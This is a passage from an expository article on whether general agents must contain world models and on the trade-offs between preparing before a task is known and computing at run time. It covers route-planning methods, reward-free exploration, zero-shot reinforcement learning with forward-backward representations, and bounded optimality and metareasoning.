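| Maximum depth | 500 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts, it is typically off by about 0.03.

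At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This supports Richens and colleagues' claim that the method does not depend on a strict limit on failure for every goal.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agents acquire models they weren't given, because all the agents in it learned an explicit model and planned with it. The recovery program had no access to this model, but the researchers knew there was one to find. The experiment didn't include agents trained without a model.

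### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would succeed at least half as often as the best policy on every goal about the sticky door, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

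The limits on the error are also looser. For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's formula gives 0.18 at δ = 0 and 0.22 at δ = 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for agents that don't randomise. He also shows that an agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternative sequences, such as a run of openings or a run of failures. The goals in the original proof have more than 33 million alternatives, because "at most *k* of 25 pushes" and "more than *k*" together cover all 2^25 sequences of results.

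He extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a robot that can't tell one place from another can turn left or right and then act at random forever. It will eventually achieve its goal of pushing the door ten times, though it may never find out that it has. With no deadline, this works as well as any other strategy. The robot only has to get the first turn right, and for that it needs information about the door.

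Cifuentes points out two weaknesses in this result. First, the goals refer to the true states of the world, not to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same and the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be perfect without any information about the transition probabilities. Second, the theorem might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the door.

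### New goals and new surroundings

Richens and Tom Everitt had already published a related result in 2024. Richens and colleagues describe it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a *causal* model, one of what causes what as well as what happens.

Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together when a robot presses a button. The light may trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer may trigger the light. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the robot can pursue any goal involving the light and the buzzer without knowing which device triggers the other. But if somebody removes the bulb, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the button will still sound the buzzer.

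Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new surroundings than to adapt to new goals. The transition probabilities do contain some causal information, since they specify what each of the agent's actions does. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs for new goals alone.

### Does the agent use the model?

The designers of the door-pushing robot could install a table of 11 first moves, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 10. The table wouldn't contain the number 0.7, and the robot would never use that probability to predict anything, but we could still recover it by finding where the moves change from right to left. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

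Like the wet-ground circuit, the table contains its designers' conclusions without the premises. But the choice for each value of *k* narrows the range of probabilities for which the table would be right, so anyone with the whole table can work backwards to estimate them. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for many things, including simulators, video generators and models that predict the effects of actions, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

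Brooks might reply that the model still exists only in the observer's interpretation. Virgo and colleagues accept something close to this in their version of the good regulator theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its surroundings stay within a set of acceptable states forever. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about which states its surroundings might be in, and as updating them when it receives new sensor readings. On this account, even machines that seem to have no model have one, though it may be trivial. An agent with a single internal state, for example, can have only one belief, which never changes.

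The estimates in Richens and colleagues' theorem are harder to dismiss as an observer's interpretation, because they have to be approximately true. In the door example, a robot whose choices implied the wrong probability would fail at some of the goals. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which allows people to fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's behaviour. Someone might fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but those beliefs need not match its world.

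An agent may also have an excellent model but plan so badly, and fail so many goals, that nobody can recover the model from its behaviour. If the agent is a neural network, researchers might still find the model by training a second program to predict facts about the world, such as the positions of pieces on a game board, from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues' method needs only the agent's choices, so it also works on agents whose weights are private.

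### Is there a way to avoid learning a model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". In machine learning, a *model-free* agent is one trained without a component that predicts the effects of its actions. The theorem allows for this kind of training, but implies that any agent it makes competent at enough deep goals will have acquired the information in a model. Leaving out the component therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of learning how the world works, although developers may still find model-free training easier.

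Even with an accurate model, finding a good policy can take an enormous amount of computation, as it can for Jonsson and Bäckström's switch-setting robot. Richens and colleagues write that people can use an accurate model to find good policies for any well-defined goal, but they allow for this difficulty when they say that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

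The theorem's assumptions are demanding, because they include competence at goals people are unlikely to give a robot, such as making a door open on at most 12 of its next 25 pushes. Richens and colleagues answer that the proof uses only a small set of the goals of depth *n*, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at all of them, and that other sets would probably work too. This weakens the assumption about the agent, but the goals used in the proof are still much more like tests of prediction than ordinary jobs. Whether competence at ordinary jobs also requires a full model depends on whether the jobs are varied enough for errors in the model to lead the agent to the wrong action, as in Wentworth's argument.

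Agents can also lack information about rare events. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping each time it crosses a wet floor. For *n* = 51 and δ = 0, the formula allows an error of 0.02, which is twice the probability of slipping. With 25 crossings, a perfect robot would make the same choices for any probability below about 2.7%, so nobody could tell from its choices whether the floor was slightly dangerous or completely safe. To reduce the error limit to a tenth of the probability, the robot would have to be competent at goals of depth 19,801. If a slip damaged the robot so badly that it could never get back to the floor, the theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

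## What does it cost to prepare before the task is known?

An agent with an accurate model of its world still has to work out what to do, and its designers can do some of that work before anyone gives it a task. Road navigation is a good example for measuring how much work this preparation takes, because designers have the map in advance, every journey is a new task, and researchers have timed many ways of preparing.

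### Four ways to find a route

*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares methods on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Each task is to find the shortest travel time between a randomly chosen start and destination. All the methods below give the exact answer, so they differ only in the computing time and memory they need.

Plain search needs no preparation. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which checks junctions in order of their distance from the start until it reaches the destination. For an average journey, it checks 9.3 million junctions, about half the map.

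To prepare a *contraction hierarchy*, a program removes junctions from the map one at a time, beginning with the least important. If the quickest route between two of a removed junction's neighbours ran through it, the program adds a shortcut between them with the same travel time. To find a route, the program searches from both ends at once, moving only to more important junctions. Both searches always reach the most important junction on the best route, and they visit only about 280 junctions.

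With *hub labels*, every junction has a stored list of other junctions, called its hubs, with the travel time to each. The program that builds the lists ensures that any two junctions share at least one hub on the quickest route between them. Answering a query then means adding the two travel times for each shared hub and taking the smallest sum, without searching the map.

A full table stores the travel time for every pair of junctions, which comes to about 324 trillion entries.

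| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | None | 0.4 GiB | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchy | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 37 minutes | 18.8 GiB | 0.56 microseconds |
| Full table | 145.5 hours | 1.2 million GiB | 0.06 microseconds |

These times are for a single processor core. A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte. The figures for the full table are estimates, and Bast and colleagues point out that a machine with more than a petabyte of memory would probably look things up more slowly.

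### When preparation pays for itself

Suppose preparation takes time *P* and reduces the time per query from *q*₀ to *q*₁. After *N* queries, the prepared system has used *P* + *Nq*₁ and the unprepared one *Nq*₀. Preparation has therefore saved time once

*N* > *P* / (*q*₀ − *q*₁)

A contraction hierarchy takes 300 seconds to prepare and saves about 2.195 seconds per query, so it makes up its preparation time after 137 queries. Hub labels do so after 1,012 queries and the full table after about 239,000.

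The first five minutes of preparation save nearly all the time that preparation can save. If the designers already have a contraction hierarchy, adding hub labels takes another 32 minutes and saves only about 109 microseconds per query, so it takes about 17.5 million queries to make up the extra time. Going from hub labels to the full table would take about a trillion queries to make up.

The rule counts only computing time. It leaves out storage, the reason the full table is impractical, and gives a second of overnight computing the same weight as a second during which a driver is waiting. If the designers give waiting ten times the weight, then after 14 queries the weighted time saved by the contraction hierarchy makes up for the time spent building it.

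The rule also requires the preparation to stay valid. If traffic changes the travel times every minute, *N* is only the number of queries in one minute, and the designers have to repeat the preparation every minute.

### Layout first, costs next, journey last

Drivers also have different preferences, such as taking the fastest route, taking the shortest or avoiding ferries. Each preference corresponds to a different *cost function*, which assigns a cost to every stretch of road. A contraction hierarchy prepared for one cost function does not work for another.

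Customizable route planning splits the work according to when the information arrives. It first processes the road layout, which rarely changes. A program divides the map into nested cells with as few roads as possible crossing between them, then adds shortcuts between the points where roads enter and leave each cell. The shortcuts don't yet have values such as travel time or distance. This stage takes 12 minutes on 12 processor cores.

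Once the program has a cost function, it calculates the cost of every shortcut, working up from the smallest cells to the largest. This customization takes 0.37 seconds on the same 12 cores, or 0.036 seconds with graphics processors. Each cost function needs 0.07 GiB, in addition to the 3.11 GiB that all of them share.

In the last stage, the program receives a start and a destination, searches from both, and uses the shortcuts to jump across cells that contain neither. A query takes about 1.65 milliseconds, 15 times as long as with a contraction hierarchy.

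Designers accept slower queries to get a system that can cope with new cost functions. When Bast and colleagues added the time taken by U-turns, the version of a contraction hierarchy that used less storage took 29 minutes to prepare on 12 cores, up from 2, and 2.27 milliseconds per query, up from 0.11. The customizable method still took 0.37 seconds to customize and 1.67 milliseconds per query.

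By the break-even rule, customization alone is worthwhile by the third query, since it uses at most 0.37 × 12 = 4.4 seconds of processor time and saves about 2.19 seconds per query compared with plain search. It shortens the wait from the first query, to 0.37 seconds plus a couple of milliseconds instead of 2.2 seconds, so a driver could have a personal cost function for a single trip.

These methods are fast because few roads cross from one region to another, and long routes converge on a small network of motorways. Bast and colleagues say that most of the methods are hardly faster than plain search on some other kinds of network, and that preparation helps much less with bus and train timetables. As with compilability, preparation works when the answers have something in common. Researchers have tried to define what distinguishes road networks from other networks. One definition, *highway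 dimension*, is roughly the number of junctions needed in any one area so that every long shortest route there passes through at least one of them. It was introduced to explain why existing methods were fast, and researchers then used it to predict, correctly, that hub labels would be fast too, before anyone had programmed them. Work on the customizable method continues, for example in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026).

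### Exploring before there is a goal

Unlike the designers of a navigation system, who start with a map, an agent in an unfamiliar building has to explore and make its own, possibly before anyone tells it what the map is for. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study how much exploration this takes.

In this setting, the world has *S* states and *A* actions, and the agent explores in episodes of *H* steps, observing which states it visits but receiving no rewards. After exploration ends, it receives a reward function, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, and must find a policy using only the data it has collected. The policy's expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible. With high probability, the same data must be good enough for every such reward function.

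For each state and each step of the episode, Jin and colleagues' algorithm defines a reward for being in that state at that step and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then follows policies chosen at random from this set and counts how often each action leads to each state, to estimate the transition probabilities. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the expected reward. Once the real reward function is given, any standard planner can use the estimated probabilities.

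The number of episodes grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| What the agent has to be ready for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known while exploring | *SAH*²/ε² |
| Any reward function: minimum for any algorithm | *S*²*AH*²/ε² |
| Any reward function: enough for Jin and colleagues' algorithm | *S*²*AH*⁵/ε² |

The last formula has another term that matters less as ε gets smaller. Doubling the number of states doubles the exploration needed for one known reward but quadruples it for all rewards. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), need fewer episodes, but none can avoid the extra factor of *S*.

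### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose a button dispenses one of 1,000 equally likely kinds of ticket, and an agent wants to know whether the button is worth pressing. If the agent knows from the start which 500 kinds win a prize, it only has to estimate the chance of winning. After 400 presses, its estimate will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate would be just as accurate with 10,000 kinds of ticket.

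Now suppose the agent presses the button 400 times before anyone says which tickets win. About 670 of the tickets will not have come up. If those turn out to be the winning tickets, the agent will estimate from its data that the button never wins, when it actually wins about 67% of the time. To estimate the chance of winning accurately for any set of winning tickets, the agent has to learn how likely each ticket is, and the number of presses this takes grows with the number of tickets.

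Jin and colleagues' proof of the minimum uses a similar choice. From one state, each action can lead to any of many states with nearly equal probabilities, and the agent needs about *SA*/ε² episodes to be ready for every reward. They then put roughly *S* such choices into one world, and the agent has to learn about each separately, which raises the number of episodes to about *S*²*A*/ε². Longer episodes add the factor of *H*².

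The break-even rule applies here too, with episodes in place of seconds. Learning *N* tasks from scratch would take about *N* × *SAH*²/ε² episodes. Preparing for every possible reward takes at least *S* times as many episodes as learning one task, so it can't save episodes overall until there are roughly *S* tasks. Under the guarantee for Jin and colleagues' own algorithm, the threshold is *SH*³ tasks, or a million for 1,000 states and ten-step episodes. An agent may still have to prepare if it won't be able to explore again after it receives a task.

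### A short list of tasks

Someone who chose the winning tickets without seeing the data would almost never pick exactly the ones that had not come up. The danger comes from having to be right about every possible list at once. There are 2^1,000 such lists, and few agents will ever get that many tasks.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies an agent that must be ready for *N* tasks. Its algorithm needs at most about log(*N*)*H*⁵*SA*/ε² episodes, and any algorithm needs at least about log(*N*)*H*²*SA*/ε². A factor of log *N* replaces the extra factor of *S*, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only triples both bounds.

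The agent can explore without seeing the tasks, as long as it knows how many there will be. Each extra task is another chance for the data to be misleading, but the chance of being badly misled on any one task falls exponentially as the agent collects more data, so a modest amount of extra data makes up for many extra tasks. The same reasoning explains what preparing for everything requires, since the base-2 logarithm of 2^1,000 is 1,000, the number of tickets. Zhang and colleagues prove that the factor of log *N* is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent sees only samples of each task's rewards.

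Structure in the world can also remove the extra difficulty of preparing before the task is known. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, where known features determine both the transition probabilities and which rewards are allowed, so the agent doesn't have to prepare for arbitrary rewards.

### From a reward to a vector

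Jin and colleagues' agent gathers its information in advance, but it still has to plan when it is given the reward. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) considers a stricter requirement. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, the agent first learns without rewards, and must then produce a good policy for any new reward at once, using only elementary calculations. With unlimited storage, the designers could list all possible rewards to some precision and store a policy for each, but 100 states and ten levels of reward would require 10^100 policies.

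A better method starts from the *successor measure*, which counts how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. Later visits count for less: a visit *t* steps further on is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π, its expected discounted visits to state *s*′ are

*M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σ γ^*t* Pr(*s*_{*t*+1} = *s*′ | *s*, *a*, π)

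The value of taking that action, for any reward function *r*, is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′)

where the sum is over all states *s*′. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits always add up to 10. Suppose that a robot that turns left and then follows its usual patrol can expect 5 visits to the corridor, 3 to the charger and 2 to the lab. If the reward is 1 for being in the lab, turning left is worth 2. If it is 1 for the charger and −1 for the corridor, turning left is worth 3 − 5 = −2. The robot doesn't have to simulate its patrol again for each reward.

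These figures only apply if the robot keeps to its usual patrol, though, and the best behaviour depends on the reward. *Successor features* deal with this by describing each state with a short list of *d* numbers, φ(*s*), and training the agent on a whole family of policies. Each policy π_*z* has its own vector *z* of *d* numbers:

ψ(*s*, *a*, *z*) = E[Σ γ^*t* φ(*s*_{*t*+1}) | *s*, *a*, π_*z*]

π_*z*(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest ψ(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*

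ψ predicts how much of each feature the agent will encounter, and *z* specifies how much each feature is worth. When a new reward function arrives, the agent uses linear regression on the states in its data to find the *z* that brings φ(*s*) · *z* closest to *r*(*s*). It then follows the policy π_*z*. If the match is exact and training was perfect, this policy is optimal.

Suppose the robot has two features, one that is 1 when it is in the lab and one that is 1 when it is on a wet floor. A reward of 10 for the lab and −2 for wet floors becomes *z* = (10, −2), and the robot can handle any other trade-off between the two just as quickly. But if the reward is for being in the kitchen, where the floor is always dry, the regression gives *z* = (0, 0) and the robot has no reason to prefer any action. To prevent this, the designers would have had to include a feature for the kitchen before training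 the robot.

### Learning the features too

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the need to choose features before training as a shortcoming of successor features that forward-backward representations address. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced these. They train two neural networks, *F* and *B*, so that

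*F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′) ρ(*s*′) ≈ *M*^π_*z*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

π_*z*(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*

where ρ(*s*′) is how common state *s*′ is in the training data. Roughly, *F* summarises where the agent will go from a state, and *B* summarises the ways of getting to one. Training uses no rewards. A new reward becomes a vector by averaging over the states in the data:

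*z*_*r* = E[*r*(*s*) *B*(*s*)]

If the first equation holds exactly, substituting it into the formula for *Q* gives the value of an action under any policy π_*z* in the family as *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*_*r*. For the policy with *z* = *z*_*r*, this is *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*_*r*) · *z*_*r*, which is the quantity that the policy maximises. A policy that always picks the best action by its own correct values can't be improved, so this policy is optimal for *r*.

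Many tasks are easy to put into this form. To reach a state *g*, the agent uses *z* = *B*(*g*). To reach it while avoiding another state *h*, it uses *B*(*g*) minus some multiple of *B*(*h*). Touati and Ollivier's agents did this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, without having been trained to avoid anything.

### How long the vector has to be

Touati and Ollivier show that two numbers can be enough for an agent that only has to reach places. For example, a robot on a ring of 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11 like the hours on a clock, can move one place either way or stay. *B* gives a position's horizontal and vertical coordinates on a circle, and *F* gives the coordinates of the position the robot would move to. The dot product of *F* and the goal's *B* is the cosine of the angle between the next position and the goal. If the robot is at 3 and the goal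 is 6, moving to 4 scores 0.5, staying scores 0 and moving to 2 scores −0.5, so the robot moves to 4. Two coordinates are enough to take it to any goal by a shortest route, even on a ring of a million positions.

If we instead reward the robot equally for being at 0 or at 6, it should go to whichever is nearer. But these positions are opposite each other, so their vectors cancel and *z* = (0, 0). The robot would treat this task the same as one with no reward. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, agents trained with vectors that had many more components did find the nearer of two goals.

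A longer vector can still have this problem. The agent gets *z*_*r* from *r* by adding and averaging, so if *r* can vary in more independent ways than *z* has numbers, some nonzero rewards must produce a *z* of zero. To handle every reward exactly, Touati and Ollivier use as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that fewer are not enough. On the ring this means 12 × 3 = 36 numbers instead of two, as many as it takes to write out the full reward function. In a world with continuous positions, no finite number is enough.

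*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts successor features, which can represent only rewards built from features chosen beforehand, with forward-backward representations, which can in theory represent any reward. Touati and colleagues had already pointed out that the difference is smaller than it looks, because with *d* numbers either method is exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards. In practice, forward-backward representations have the advantage that training chooses the family, and developers can enlarge it without designing more features.

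The family learned in training tends to preserve the broad layout of a world and lose fine detail. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent using 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal. With 75 numbers, its representation of the reward's location was much sharper. About 100 numbers were enough to navigate in Ms. Pac-Man from screen pixels alone.

Designers can get more out of a short vector if they know something about future tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier assumed that rewards would depend only on the character's position, so they trained *B* on that position alone. *F* still received the whole screen, because avoiding monsters affects where the character can go. Touati and Ollivier warn that planning for every conceivable reward in a large environment may be too general to be practical.

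They also prove that small training errors reduce the policy's total reward by only a limited amount. Suppose γ = 0.99 and no reward is larger than 1, so the total can't exceed 100. If the predicted visits are off by no more than 0.01 on average, the policy's total is within 3 points of the best. But 0.01 is a small error when the visits add up to 100, and with a short vector the error may be much larger, however long the training. Zheng and colleagues show that whenever *d* is too small for an exact solution, there are rewards for which the predicted values have arbitrarily large errors.

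### Zero-shot agents in practice

In 2022, Touati and colleagues ran an early systematic test on 13 simulated tasks, using several sets of recorded experience. They compared forward-backward representations with successor features based on ten ways of choosing φ. For comparison, they also trained a separate conventional agent for each task, using the same experience with that task's rewards added. With good recordings, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the conventional agents' performance without any training on the task. Successor features came close with one choice of φ and were inconsistent with most of the others.

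In road navigation, preparation took time and storage but still produced the best routes. Here it also reduces performance. An agent that performs 15% worse on every task may still be worthwhile for a thousand minor tasks, but developers would do better to train specifically for a single very important task. They can also combine the two approaches by starting with the zero-shot policy and training it further on the task.

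Zheng and colleagues found that training is also difficult because *F* has to predict the results of following policies that *F* itself defines, so a change in either changes the other. The standard proof that this kind of training converges does not apply, although the training might still converge. In a test world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers, the predictions were still wrong after 100,000 training steps.

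The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns to predict the results of a single fixed policy, the one that produced the recorded experience. At each state, the agent then picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy from then on. In the three-state world, the errors became negligible within 40,000 steps. But predicting one fixed policy is an easier problem, and choosing actions this way improves on that policy only once. The resulting policy may therefore fall short when finding the best one takes several rounds of improvement.

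Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed the earlier methods themselves, because published results on the same benchmarks disagreed. Some of their scores are below, and can be compared only within a row:

| Simulated tasks | Original FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
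| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB did about 1.4 times as well as the original on average over all ten groups of tasks, but much of its advantage comes from a few groups. The gain in the large maze is smaller than the variation between training runs. Both versions did very badly at moving a cube. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because the only reward in such tasks is for reaching the goal, so a single *B* vector has to represent the whole task. The method that scored 30 learns distances to goals explicitly. Preparing for any reward seems to have made these agents worse at a common kind of task than an agent prepared more narrowly.

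Forward-backward training assumes that somebody has already explored the world well, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works on how to do that. According to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on a fixed set of recordings can lead to errors about actions missing from the recordings. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends forward-backward training to goals that can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for separate steps, such as dividing time equally between all the rooms in a building.

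The policy for *z*_*r* may not be the best one the agent has learned for the task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) therefore adds a step in which the agent searches the family for a better vector after it receives the task. Most of the preparation is still useful, because the search is over *d* numbers instead of whole policies, but the agent no longer responds immediately.

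## How much computation should be left for run time?

A zero-shot agent that searches for a better vector after receiving its task responds more slowly but behaves better. Allen Newell treated this trade-off as a general property of intelligent systems in the "Preparation and Deliberation" section of *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990).

### Stored knowledge against search

Newell plots each system as a point on a chart. One axis measures how much knowledge the system has stored, roughly as a number of rules, and the other measures how many situations it examines before it acts. Both scales are logarithmic. Curves join systems that perform equally well, and they slope downwards because a system that knows more about each situation can examine fewer of them. Other curves join systems that take the same resources to build and run. The best design for a given level of performance is the point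 on its curve that takes the fewest resources.

Human chess masters and chess machines balance stored knowledge and run-time computation very differently. A human master recognises tens of thousands of patterns and examines perhaps a hundred positions before moving. Hitech, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, had much less stored knowledge and examined roughly ten million positions per move.

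Substituting search for knowledge takes a lot of computation. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Good pruning reduces the effective number to about the square root of 35, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about six. If designers can add knowledge that improves play as much as one extra move of look-ahead, they can cut the search to about a sixth without weakening the program.

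Search can be easier to add than knowledge. At the 1980 world computer chess championship, Belle, which had special hardware for updating and evaluating positions, tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched selectively. Belle won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. However, this was only one playoff, and Belle had a hardware advantage as well as a different method.

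### The best program for a given machine

The chart doesn't tell a designer which point to choose. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turn the choice into a precise problem. Let *M* be a machine, L_*M* the finite set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. Every program *l* has an expected value V(*l*, *M*, **E**), which is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs *l* in those environments. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

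*l*_opt = the *l* in L_*M* with the highest V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

Bounded optimality differs from *perfect rationality*, which requires the best action at every instant, and from *calculative rationality*, which requires only that the agent eventually return what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it will lose on time. A perfectly rational player would make the best move before its clock ran out, and no computer can run such a program. A bounded-optimal program must exist, however, because a machine with 8 megabytes of memory has a finite number of possible programs (2^67,108,864), and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules.

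The definition doesn't help anyone find that program, which was Tash's objection to Russell's approach. Russell and Subramanian answer this objection for a narrow class of agents. Each agent has several decision procedures, all of which recommend an action for the same input. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from its recommendation. The agent runs some of the procedures in a fixed order and, when it has to act, follows the recommendation of the highest-quality one that has finished.

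In one example, an agent's designers can choose among three procedures. The quick one has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the medium one has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow one has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If the agent has a fixed deadline, the designers should install only the best procedure that finishes in time, which is the medium one for a deadline of 6 seconds. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by 0.05, they should install the procedure with the highest net value. This is the slow one, since the net values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35.

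An unpredictable deadline can make it worth running more than one procedure. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it comes. The middle column below gives the expected values for these procedures. The last column gives the values if the quick procedure's quality is raised to 0.3.

| Procedures run | Quick quality 0.2 | Quick quality 0.3 |
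|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Running the quick procedure first gives the agent something to act on during the 5 seconds the medium one takes, but delays the medium one's answer by 2 seconds. With the original numbers, the gain (5 × 0.2) and the loss (2 × 0.5) cancel. With the better quick procedure, the gain is larger.

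Russell and Subramanian apply this to a simulated machine that reads postcodes on letters. The next letter may arrive at any moment, and the machine must then send the current one somewhere, even if only to the reject bin. They assume that the machine can choose from 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 time units to run, and that the slower ones are more accurate. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

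The machine deliberates about each letter, but its designers choose in advance which networks it runs and in what order. There is always a best sequence that runs the networks in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2^40 sequences to consider, or about 1.1 trillion. The designers don't have to try them all, because a standard method builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones in about *n*²*L* steps, where *n* is the number of networks and *L* their total running time. Here that is 40² × 820, or about 1.3 million steps.

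In the theory, the designers know how long each procedure takes and how likely each deadline is. They can learn the procedures, and how good each one is, from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the true value, then with high probability the resulting agent is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best.

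Designers who don't know the deadlines can still do reasonably well. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which lets the designer's program run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They construct programs that meet this standard whatever the time limits are, by running versions designed for 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and keeping the best answer. At any time after the first second, the agent has finished a version designed for at least a quarter of the time that has passed. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

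### When to stop thinking

A fixed sequence of procedures treats every letter alike. An agent that can see how its own deliberation is going may do better by stopping early on easy cases. Russell and Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), treat a computation as an action, with a cost and a benefit. The benefit is that the agent may choose a better external action afterwards. The *value of a computation* is

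E[value of the best action after computing] − value of the best action now − cost of the time

Both action values are the agent's estimates. A computation that can't change which action looks best has no benefit, however much it reveals.

As an example, a delivery robot plans routes by simulation. Each simulation takes 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, and produces a route that is equally likely to take any time between 8 and 18 minutes. The robot can keep the best route found so far. If that route takes *b* minutes, one more simulation beats it with probability (*b* − 8)/10, by (*b* − 8)/2 minutes on average. The expected saving is therefore

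(*b* − 8)² / 20

If the robot's best route so far takes 14 minutes, another simulation takes 0.2 minutes and saves 1.8 on average, so the robot should continue. With an 11-minute route, another simulation saves 0.45 minutes on average and is still worthwhile. With a 10-minute route, the average saving equals the 0.2 minutes spent simulating, so the robot should set off once it finds a route shorter than 10 minutes. On average, it will run five simulations, which take a minute, and choose a 9-minute route. The whole delivery therefore averages 10 minutes, compared with 13.2 for a robot that takes the first route it finds.

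If the robot's processor were four times slower, each simulation would take 0.8 minutes and the robot should accept any route shorter than 12 minutes. The right amount of deliberation depends on the machine, as the definition of bounded optimality implies. The designers can calculate the threshold for each processor in advance, so the robot only has to compare a route's time with the threshold to decide whether to continue.

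Looking only one computation ahead works here because each improvement makes the next one less valuable, but in other cases it can stop an agent too early. Suppose the robot knows a route that takes 10 minutes and a shortcut through two doors, each with a 50% chance of being open. The shortcut takes 4 minutes if both are open and 18 if either is locked. The robot can search its records to find out whether each door is open. If it learns that one is open, the shortcut still takes 11 minutes on average, so neither search alone would change the robot's choice of route. A program that valued each search separately would therefore do neither, even though doing both would save an average of 1.5 minutes, because a quarter of the time the robot would find that both doors are open.

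An agent could consider every combination of computations, but this can take longer than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore recommend judging the whole program by its performance over all the situations it will meet. By that standard, a program with a crude stopping rule that takes no time can do better than one with a perfect rule that is slow.

### Storing the results of deliberation

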